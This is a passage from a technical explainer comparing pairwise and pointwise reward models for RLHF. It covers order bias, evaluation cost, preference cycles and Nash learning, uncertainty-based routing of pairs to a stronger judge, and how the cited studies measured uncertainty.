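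This may be only a misprint, since the reversed copies would otherwise have no purpose. The README for the released code includes training commands but not the loss. The model's good accuracy doesn't confirm a misprint either, because Xu and colleagues combine both orders when they test it, which would cancel a constant preference for the first position and could leave a useful signal. On their conference poster, they describe the winner-first loss as "well-defined binary classification", which is true only with one of the two remedies.

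### What the comparisons still leave open

The target is unique only for pairs that occur in the training data, a limit that Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose annotators compare a with b, b with c, and c with d. In a pointwise model, these three margins determine the other three by addition. In an unrestricted pairwise model, the outputs for a and c, a and d, and b and d could take any values without changing the loss. The pairwise model therefore leaves more margins undetermined than the pointwise one.

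A developer can fill in these missing outputs by comparing the responses in each pair, such as a and c, but no comparison within the prompt can determine an offset. In practice, a neural network predicts the missing outputs from similar pairs, and new comparisons can test its predictions.

Even for a pair in the training data, one judgement doesn't determine a finite output, because the loss keeps falling as the output moves further in the winner's favour. The same is true of a pointwise margin.

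Because p has a unique target, an error bar on p describes uncertainty that more labels could resolve, though the error bar itself may still be poor. If several pairwise models disagree about p, the disagreement can't come from offsets, but the same is true when several pointwise models disagree about margins.

### Order bias

Even when a network is trained with the correct loss, its output may still depend on the order of the answers. Suppose p(x, a, b) is 0.8 and p(x, b, a) is 0.4, so each answer gets a higher probability when it comes first. Half the difference between the outputs, 0.2, estimates a's margin over b. Half their sum, 0.6, measures the order bias, with 0.5 meaning no bias.

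Xu and colleagues use half the difference as the predicted margin and average the uncertainty estimates from the two orders. Language models that act as judges have the same problem. *SCOPE*, a method for accepting only verdicts that meet a chosen error rate, asks the judge about each pair in both orders and combines the responses. Combining the orders doesn't remove other biases. A model that overrates long answers will probably do so in both positions.

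### The number of evaluations

A pointwise model runs once for each of K answers. Comparing every pair in both orders takes K(K − 1) runs.

| Answers | Pointwise runs | Pairwise runs, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 16 | 16 | 240 |
| 64 | 64 | 4,032 |

A pairwise model also has to read two answers in each run. If a prompt has 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and each of four answers has 500, a pointwise model reads 2,800 tokens and a pairwise model reads 14,400. Xu and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 19,456 prompts during reinforcement learning. Scoring those answers takes 233,472 runs with a pairwise model and 77,824 with a pointwise model.

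Developers can reduce the number of model runs by comparing fewer pairs. Comparing every answer with one reference in both orders takes 2K runs, but any misjudgement of the reference then affects every margin. A knockout tournament finds a winner among K answers in K − 1 matches, or 2(K − 1) runs if each match is run in both orders, but the winner can depend on the draw if the preferences contain a cycle.

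A model can also drop the Bradley-Terry assumption without reading the answers together. Xu and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues' *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2025), which proposes a "general preference model". One way to build such a model is to give each answer two numbers, u and v, and set

p(x, y1, y2) = u1v2 − v1u2.

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of p, so this model is antisymmetric. It needs only K runs, followed by arithmetic that takes little compute. If v is 1 for every answer, p is u1 − u2 and the model is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. But it can also represent a cycle. If three answers have (u, v) equal to (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each by 0.87.

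Comparisons don't determine these numbers uniquely. If we add s times each answer's v to its u, using the same s for every answer, all the outputs stay the same. When v is always 1, this adds the same constant to every u, as with pointwise scores. An error bar on u would therefore have the same problem as an error bar on a pointwise score. The network also processes each answer separately, so it can't compare a claim in one answer with the other answer.

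### No verdict on a single answer

If both answers to a tax question are wrong, a pairwise model may output 3 because one is clearer and less wrong. A developer can't use that output to decide whether to show either answer to a user.

Comparisons alone don't determine the overall level of a pointwise model's scores, so a pairwise model gives up less than it seems to by not scoring answers individually. But developers can test a pointwise model's scores against human ratings and adjust them with anchor labels. With a pairwise model, they can make an absolute decision about an answer only by comparing it with a reference that experts have judged acceptable.

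### Row averages and cycles

A pairwise model's outputs for a group of answers form a table. Each row holds one answer's margins over the others, and the average of those margins is that answer's RLOO advantage. Here are the advantages for three sets of margins.

| Margins | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B 1, B over C 1, A over C 2 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
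| A over B 1, B over C 1, A over C 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| A over B 1, B over C 1, C over A 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The margins in the top row are additive, so scores of 1, 0 and −1 reproduce them exactly. In the bottom row, each answer wins one comparison and loses another by the same amount, so all the advantages are zero. The policy therefore gets the same signal from a perfect cycle as from three answers that everyone considers equally good.

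The middle row shows what averaging does to margins that only partly fit a ranking. Dividing each row's sum by K instead of K − 1 gives scores of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which are the least-squares fit to the margins. These scores imply margins of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Subtracting these from the original margins leaves a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.5. Row averaging keeps the scores and discards the cycle, so within each group of answers the pairwise model acts as a pointwise model with centred scores.

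Margins can fail to add up even when the verdicts are consistent. During policy training, Xu and colleagues convert each verdict from their stronger judge into a margin of 2, 0 or −2. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, the margin of A over C is 2, although the margins of A over B and B over C add up to 4.

With a cycle, the advantages also depend on which answers the policy samples. Suppose the group in the bottom row had a second copy of B. The advantages would become 1/3 for A, 0 for each B and −1/3 for C. The training step would make A more likely because A beats B and B is common. Once A is common, C gets the positive advantage because it beats A. The policy may keep circling instead of settling.

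### Cycles from consistent people

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member ranks the answers consistently. Suppose three equal groups of judges rank three answers as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two thirds of the judges then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A pairwise model can represent this cycle by giving each of these preferences a margin of 0.69. If the judges see the three pairs equally often, the closest Bradley-Terry model predicts an even split for each pair.

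Munos and colleagues cite such populations as one reason to drop the Bradley-Terry model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise calls the assumption of transitivity a "decisive disadvantage", because real preferences may contain cycles.

A cycle has no best answer, so Munos and colleagues define the goal as a contest between policies. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a judge prefers an answer from policy π to one from policy π′. Nash learning from human feedback looks for

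π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible. This policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by switching to another policy when both play it. In the example, a policy that always gives answer A loses two thirds of the time to one that always gives C. An equal mix of the three answers ties with every opponent. If one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium is simply to give that answer every time.

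They also argue that the equilibrium reflects a diverse population better than choosing the answer with the highest reward. In their example, three nearly equal groups each have one firm preference and are otherwise indifferent, which again produces a cycle. If the first group makes up 30% of the population and the others 35% each, maximizing a Bradley-Terry reward puts all the probability on the first answer. If the first group grows to 36% and the others shrink to 32% each, all the probability moves to the second answer. The equilibrium gives the three answers probabilities of about 35%, 35% and 30% in the first case, and 32%, 32% and 36% in the second.

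But this comparison leaves out the KL penalty used in ordinary RLHF. In the first case, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores differ by at most about 0.07. With a β of 0.5 and a reference policy that gives each answer equally often, the best policy under the penalty gives the three answers with probabilities of about 36%, 31% and 33%. So the sudden jump comes largely from maximizing the reward without a penalty.

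Munos and colleagues also point out that maximizing reward and winning comparisons can conflict even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one policy's answers always score 1, while another's score 10 a fifth of the time and −0.5 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average score, 1.6, but wins only 35% of comparisons with the first. A policy that could always give the best answer would avoid this conflict, but real policies have limited abilities.

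### How Nash learning trains a policy

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty to the contest and prove that it then has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, compares an answer y from the current policy with an answer y′ from a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. The training step makes y more likely in proportion to

P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2,

minus a term for the KL penalty. Each sampled answer needs only one comparison, so this method avoids the K(K − 1) runs.

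Mixing in the reference policy also helps with the circling problem. In many algorithms for such games, the average of past policies approaches the equilibrium, while the current policy may keep moving around it. Using that average would require storing many past versions of the language model, which would take a lot of memory. For a simple policy that stores a separate probability for each answer, Munos and colleagues prove that mixing makes the current policy itself approach the equilibrium. The KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps.

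Munos and colleagues tested versions of the algorithm for neural networks on text summarization, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best Nash-MD policy beat an RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons. The choice of opponent during training strongly affected the results. A policy trained against its own current version won 48.9%, and one trained only against the starting model won 14.8%, although both easily beat the starting model. Munos and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that Nash learning is better than RLHF, because the two methods used different models of human preferences and they did not tune each method carefully.

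### The case for a transitive score

A cycle in the data may be noise. If three answers are equally good and one judge decides each pair at random, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so a quarter of such triples would look cyclic even though nobody has a cyclic preference. A flexible pairwise model trained on one label per pair might learn some of this noise, whereas a pointwise model can't represent a cycle.

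More judgements can distinguish the two explanations. For any three answers, consistent scores imply that

p(x, a, b) + p(x, b, c) + p(x, c, a) = 0.

In the example with three groups of judges, the sum is 2.08. If 100 people judged each pair, the sum's standard error would be about 0.37, so the cycle would be easy to detect. Most reward-model datasets have only one label per pair and two answers per prompt, so developers can't run this test on them.

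Transitivity also lets a pointwise model add margins to predict comparisons that nobody has made. An unrestricted pairwise model has to learn this regularity from other data. If human preferences are close to transitive, the pointwise model needs fewer labels.

However, the inference is fragile when preferences are nearly unanimous. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example with three options, i, j and k. If 99% of people prefer i to k and 2% prefer k to j, Bradley-Terry implies that 67% prefer i to j. If training changes the 99% to 98.01%, the implied figure falls to 50%. If training changes it to 99.99%, the implied figure rises to 99.5% by the paper's formula, although the paper prints 96%. A pairwise model doesn't have to make this inference, but if it has no data comparing i and j, it still has to extrapolate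 from other data.

Many uses of a reward model also require a ranking. Best-of-n sampling has to return one answer, and when preferences are cyclic, any answer it returns loses to another. A developer could train separate scores for different groups of people. In the example, each group has a consistent ranking, so three sets of scores would explain the cycle and show which answer each group prefers. Training them requires knowing which group each judge belongs to, or inferring it from several judgements by the same person.

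## How well have the uncertainty estimates worked in experiments?

Two studies test uncertainty estimates for reward models in the most detail. Xu and colleagues add an uncertainty estimate to a pairwise model and use it to decide when to consult a stronger judge. Their estimate picks out likely mistakes. *RewardUQ* compares four methods for pointwise models and finds that the choice of starting model matters more than the choice of method. Neither study compares pointwise with pairwise uncertainty, so neither shows whether removing the offset improves the estimates.

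### A Gaussian process on a pairwise model

Xu and colleagues use a spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP), which replaces the last layer of a network with one whose uncertainty is higher for inputs farther from the training data. Unlike an ensemble, it needs only one model and one run per input.

The network reads a prompt and two answers as one text and turns them into a list h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary reward model would output a weighted sum of these numbers. SNGP first converts them into 4,096 random features,

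φ(h) = √(2/4096) cos(Wh + b).

The entries of W and b are random and stay fixed during training. They make φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) approximately equal to exp(−|h − h′|²/2), which measures how similar two inputs are. This measure is 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. The raw output is g = φᵀθ, where θ is a list of trained weights.

After training, one more pass over the data gives the covariance matrix Σ of those weights:

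Σ⁻¹ = τI + q₁(1 − q₁)φ₁φ₁ᵀ + … + q_N(1 − q_N)φ_Nφ_Nᵀ,

with one term for each training example. This is the Laplace approximation again, applied to features of a whole pair. For a new pair, the uncertainty u and the final output p are

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ), p = g/u.

Xu and colleagues set τ to 0.001 and λ to 10. Suppose n training examples have the same features as a new pair, and the rest have no features in common with it. Then φᵀΣφ is 1/(0.001 + nq(1 − q)). With no matching examples, u is 100, so p is close to zero and the predicted preference is close to 50%. With 40 matching examples for which the model predicts an even split, u is 1.41, and with 100 it is 1.18. Even when annotators are evenly divided, more labels lower u, as they should if u measures epistemic uncertainty.

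However, u measures uncertainty about the logit, not about which answer wins. If the model gives one side a probability of 90% in all 100 examples, u is 1.45, because probabilities far from 50% determine the logit less precisely. A rule that sends pairs with high u to a stronger judge would therefore send this pair before the evenly split one, although there is little doubt about which answer wins.

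The value of λ also makes u hard to interpret as a standard deviation. The usual approximation for averaging a sigmoid over a normal distribution divides the logit by the same expression with λ = π/8, or about 0.39. A λ of 10 shrinks uncertain outputs much more. The larger value hardly affects which pairs count as most uncertain, but it affects the margins used to train a policy.

Spectral normalization is meant to stop the network from giving very different inputs nearly the same h, which would make an unfamiliar pair look familiar. Each block of the network adds a correction to its input, and limiting how steeply that correction can vary stops it from cancelling the difference between two inputs. Xu and colleagues apply the limit only to a linear layer in the last block, so earlier blocks can still give different inputs nearly the same output.

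The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, each in both orders. Annotators had also rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 3, and the loss weights each pair by its strength. The output is therefore not exactly the logit of the share of judges who prefer an answer. If 60% of judges slightly prefer one answer (strength 1) and 40% strongly prefer the other (strength 3), the weighted votes are 0.6 and 1.2, so the model learns to favour the second answer.

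The pairwise model was only slightly less accurate with SNGP than with an ordinary last layer. It scored 87.3% rather than 87.7% on RewardBench, and 68.0% rather than 68.7% on RM-Bench.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues sent every test pair with u above a threshold to DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, they sent the same number of pairs chosen at random. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

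| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
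| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs achieved 86% of the improvement from sending them all. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1% achieved 69%.

Choosing which pairs to send to the judge by uncertainty still works better than choosing them at random when the judge's time is counted. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, took longer on uncertain pairs, which suggests that they were harder. On RewardBench, sending 24.1% of pairs chosen by uncertainty took 540 seconds and reached 90.6% accuracy, while sending 42.5% chosen at random took 541 seconds and reached 89.1%.

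But random routing is a weak baseline, because arithmetic predicts its result. DeepSeek-R1 is 20.1 points more accurate than the reward model on RM-Bench, so sending it a random 44.1% of pairs should add about 8.9 points, and the measured gain was 9.1. Beating this baseline shows that u contains some information about where the judge helps, but not that it contains more than signals that take less compute.

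One such signal is the size of p, since an output near zero means the model barely favors either answer. Xu and colleagues expect u to be a better guide, because a small p may reflect real disagreement that no judge can resolve. They didn't test this, and their benchmarks are poorly suited to testing it because both benchmarks give every pair a single correct winner, while the argument is about pairs that people disagree on.

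The subject of the prompt is another signal that takes little compute to obtain. On RM-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 beats the reward model by 36 points in mathematics and 34 in coding, but by less than 1 point in safety. Sending every mathematics and coding pair to the judge, and no others, would score about 85% without an uncertainty estimate, though it might need more calls. Xu and colleagues don't report how many pairs the router sent from each subject, so the gain could come from choosing the right subjects, the right pairs within them, or both.

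Uncertainty routing did slightly worse than random routing on the safety part of RewardBench, at 90.0% against 91.6%, when 42.5% of all pairs went to the judge. On the chat part, it scored 98.3%, above both the reward model (95.8%) and DeepSeek-R1 (95.5%). Routing can beat both models when they make different mistakes and the router tends to pick the one that is right.

Accuracy fell as u rose on both benchmarks. Xu and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁻¹³⁶ for this trend, but with thousands of pairs even a weak relationship can produce p-values this small. If they calculated the p-values over individual pairs, the correlations are only about −0.2. That is enough to make routing worthwhile, but a high u is only a weak sign that a particular prediction is wrong.

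### Training a policy with the router

Xu and colleagues then trained policies with RLOO, using the router to supply the margins. The table shows the results on three benchmarks. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge model prefers the policy's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, and AlpacaEval also corrects for answer length. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10.

| Training signal | Share sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
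|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
| Reward model alone | 0% | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| Uncertainty routing | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| Uncertainty routing | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.34% | 7.63 |
| Uncertainty routing | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| Random routing | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| Random routing | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.14% | 7.41 |
| Random routing | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

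The best Arena-Hard result is 29.8%, compared with 28.5% for random routing with a similar number of calls. Each figure has a 95% interval of about ±2 points. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the 1.3-point difference runs from roughly −1.5 to 4.1, so chance could explain the difference.

These intervals don't include the variation between training runs, which may be substantial. Xu and colleagues trained each policy once and repeated only the AlpacaEval evaluation, which they ran three times. Random routing with the fewest calls scored 26.5% on Arena-Hard, compared with 28.1% for the reward model alone, even though random routing should have produced better labels. This may be because the judge's fixed margins of 2 combine badly with the reward model's own margins, or because two training runs can differ by more than a point.

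Uncertainty routing beat random routing at all three thresholds on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which is some evidence of a real benefit, but the evidence for better policies is much weaker than the evidence for better accuracy.

No experiment in the paper includes a pointwise model. The appendix compares several learning rates, but the only model without SNGP is also pairwise. The experiments therefore don't test Xu and colleagues' mathematical argument against pointwise uncertainty.

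### Four pointwise methods on the same data

*RewardUQ* compares the methods below. The LoRA ensemble is named after low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a language model with less compute by training small matrices added to its weights.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks that share one language model's fixed features | 32 billion parameters |
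| LoRA ensemble | 8 sets of added matrices, each with its own last layer | 4 billion |
| Dropout on a DPO model | 20 runs with different features switched off at random | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | The posterior over the weights of one linear layer | 32 billion |

The researchers started from Qwen3 models, which are general language models, and Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. They tuned each method on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training pairs, and also trained it on the Skywork data (77,000 pairs) and the Tulu 3 data (273,000 pairs). They tested all the resulting models on RewardBench.

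The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian head and the head ensemble can't change the language model's features, so they gained most from starting with a Skywork model. When they started from ordinary Qwen3 models, they did worse than the two methods that adjust the language model itself.

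This result partly reflects the amount of data, since starting from a Skywork model adds more than 400 times as many preference pairs as UltraFeedback contains. The advice to start from such a model is still useful because, as *RewardUQ* points out, most earlier work started from general models.

Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. As models grew, confident correct predictions increased faster than confident mistakes decreased.

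### What the ranking score rewards

*RewardUQ* ranks the methods by a score that combines accuracy with confidence. Suppose a model gets T predictions right and F wrong, and is confident about CT of the right ones and CF of the wrong ones. Its score is

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T).

For example, a model that gets 800 of 1,000 pairs right and is confident about 400 of its correct predictions and 40 of its mistakes would score 400/840 − 40/360 = 0.37. A second model that makes the same predictions without error bars counts as confident about all of them and would score 800/840 − 200/360 = 0.40. The second model ranks higher, even though only 80% of its confident predictions are right, compared with 91% for the first.

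The score can therefore favour intervals that are too narrow. *RewardUQ* partly guards against this with a separate test of the bounds. It groups pairs by their lower bound on the preference probability and measures how far the actual win rate falls below that bound. When tuning, the researchers considered only settings where this error was at most 0.01 and the ordinary calibration error was at most 0.05.

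Overly wide bounds pass this test easily, since a range from 0.02 to 0.998 is almost never wrong. Most of the methods passed comfortably, so the test does little to distinguish between them. Only the ranking score penalizes excessive width, whether the width comes from uncertainty about the preference or about the offset.

### The effect of adding two deviations

*RewardUQ* adds the standard deviations of the two scores instead of using the standard deviation of the margin between them. It counts a prediction as confident only if the margin exceeds a fixed multiple of this sum. Offsets in the scores can inflate the sum.

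Suppose two methods predict a margin of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The first centres its scores, so each has a standard deviation of 0.15. With a multiplier of 2, the margin has to exceed 0.6, so the prediction counts as confident. The second method's scores also share a random offset with a variance of 0.25, which raises each score's standard deviation to 0.52. The margin now has to exceed 2.1, so the prediction counts as unconfident. *RewardUQ* would rank the first method higher, although both methods are equally certain about the preference.

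The multiplier also differs between methods. It is 2 for the head ensemble and dropout, but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. The rankings therefore depend on the multiplier and the treatment of the offset as well as the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

It is hard to tell how much the offset mattered. *RewardUQ* calls the centring penalty crucial, but for three of its ten starting models, the tuning procedure selected a head ensemble without one. Offsets may have been small in those ensembles, or other settings may have affected the ranking score more. Recalculating the bounds from each member's margins could show how much the offset mattered, and would need no new training.

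### How much of the spread do both answers share?

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) come closest to directly comparing score and margin uncertainty, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*. They trained ten reward models in the same way and used them to score the four parts of RewardBench from 1 to 20. For each pair, they measured how much the preferred answer's score and the margin varied across the ten models.

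If a pair's two scores have the same variance, that variance equals the variance of their average plus a quarter of the variance of the margin. The last column uses this to estimate how much of a score's variance comes from the pair's average, which comparisons between the two answers can't determine.

| Part of RewardBench | Mean variance of the score | Mean variance of the margin | Share from the pair's average |
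|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 86% |
| Chat Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 96% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 93% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 99.5% |

Nearly all the spread in these scores is therefore common to both answers. This estimate is rough because Banerjee and colleagues report the variance only for the preferred answer, but even if it were far off, most of the spread would still be common to both.

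The two measures also rank the data differently. Chat has the lowest variance of scores but the highest variance of margins. A developer deciding where to collect more labels would put Chat last if they used the variance of scores and first if they used the variance of margins.

The margin can vary a lot between models even when they all score the same answer higher, as when the average margin is 8 and its standard deviation is 1.5. If the average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the variance is much smaller, but nearly a third of the models may score the other answer higher. Banerjee and colleagues conclude from the low variance on Reasoning that preferences are much more consistent there, but the variance could also be low because the two answers are nearly identical and get similar scores. They don't test whether either variance predicts mistakes.

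*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a similar check with ten reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. It measures the variance of margins to see whether the models differ by more than a constant shift.

Banerjee and colleagues also show why covariances matter when training a policy. Let d be the list of changes a training step makes to the probabilities of a prompt's answers, and let Σ now be the covariance matrix of the answers' scores. The variance of the estimated improvement is dᵀΣd. The changes sum to zero, so an offset shared by all the answers cancels and doesn't contribute to this variance.

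A method that keeps only each score's own variance loses this cancellation. If a step moves 10 percentage points of probability from one answer to the other in a typical Reasoning pair, the variance of the estimated improvement is 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009 with the covariance included. Leaving out the covariance gives 0.01 × (4.71 + 4.71) = 0.094, which is about 100 times too large.

### Evidence from language models as judges

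Some studies compare pointwise with pairwise judgements, but they use language models that write out their verdicts, not trained reward models. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to judge 7,000 pairs of answers in both ways. Choosing answers by pointwise scores from 0 to 100 achieved 21% of the gain that perfect selection would bring over random choice, and choosing by direct comparison achieved 61%.

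The main reason was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different marks and gave both answers the same mark in 60% of pairs. When asked to compare the two answers directly, it declared a tie in only 4% of pairs. A reward model outputs a number with many decimal places and almost never ties, so direct comparison would not help it in this way. The result also did not hold when the judge chose the best of four answers with a fixed token budget, where comparing every pair did worse than giving marks.

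Landesberg also tested several ways to decide which prompts to send to a more reliable source. Sending those with a small margin between the top two answers worked poorly. Using the width of a confidence interval, or the disagreement between repeated judgements, achieved 26% of the benefit of perfect routing. However, the highest mark was tied for 99% of the prompts, so the margin was nearly always zero and could hardly guide the routing. The result therefore gives little support to Xu and colleagues' choice of u over the size of p.

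Landesberg calls random allocation "a strong baseline" for low-stakes uses, because better uncertainty estimates require extra resources and achieve only part of the possible gain. That reasoning applies less to SNGP, which adds little computation to a reward model that has to run anyway.

*SCOPE* uses more demanding baselines than random routing. It compares its uncertainty estimate for pairwise judges with four others, including the probability that the judge gives to its own verdict. A similar comparison would show whether u improves on the size of p.

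The newest systems provide little evidence on either question. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 replaced its scalar reward models with a language model that follows written criteria, and Kimi K3 ranks answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Neither developer reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated.

### The comparison that is still missing

Work published in 2026 has added methods but has not filled the gap. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* tests dropout, ensembles and several kinds of prediction interval on three preference data sets. It reports that the existing methods do better than random selection of predictions but perform inconsistently across data sets and measures, and that its own method does best. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* gives formulas for using a score's uncertainty but contains no experiments.

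No study seems to have compared the uncertainties of scores, margins and a pairwise model's predictions on the same data. To do so, researchers could train a pointwise ensemble and a pairwise ensemble from the same language model on the same comparisons. They could then rank test pairs by each kind of uncertainty and, for each kind, send the same share of the most uncertain pairs to the same judge and measure the gain in accuracy. Routing by the size of the predicted margin would be a simple baseline, and repeating the training several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

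Such an experiment could separate two possible advantages of pairwise models, which are removing the offset and reading the two answers together. If margins from the pointwise ensemble worked as well as the pairwise ensemble, and both beat the uncertainty of single scores, the benefit would come from removing the offset. If the pairwise ensemble still did better, reading the two answers together would also be improving the uncertainty estimates.
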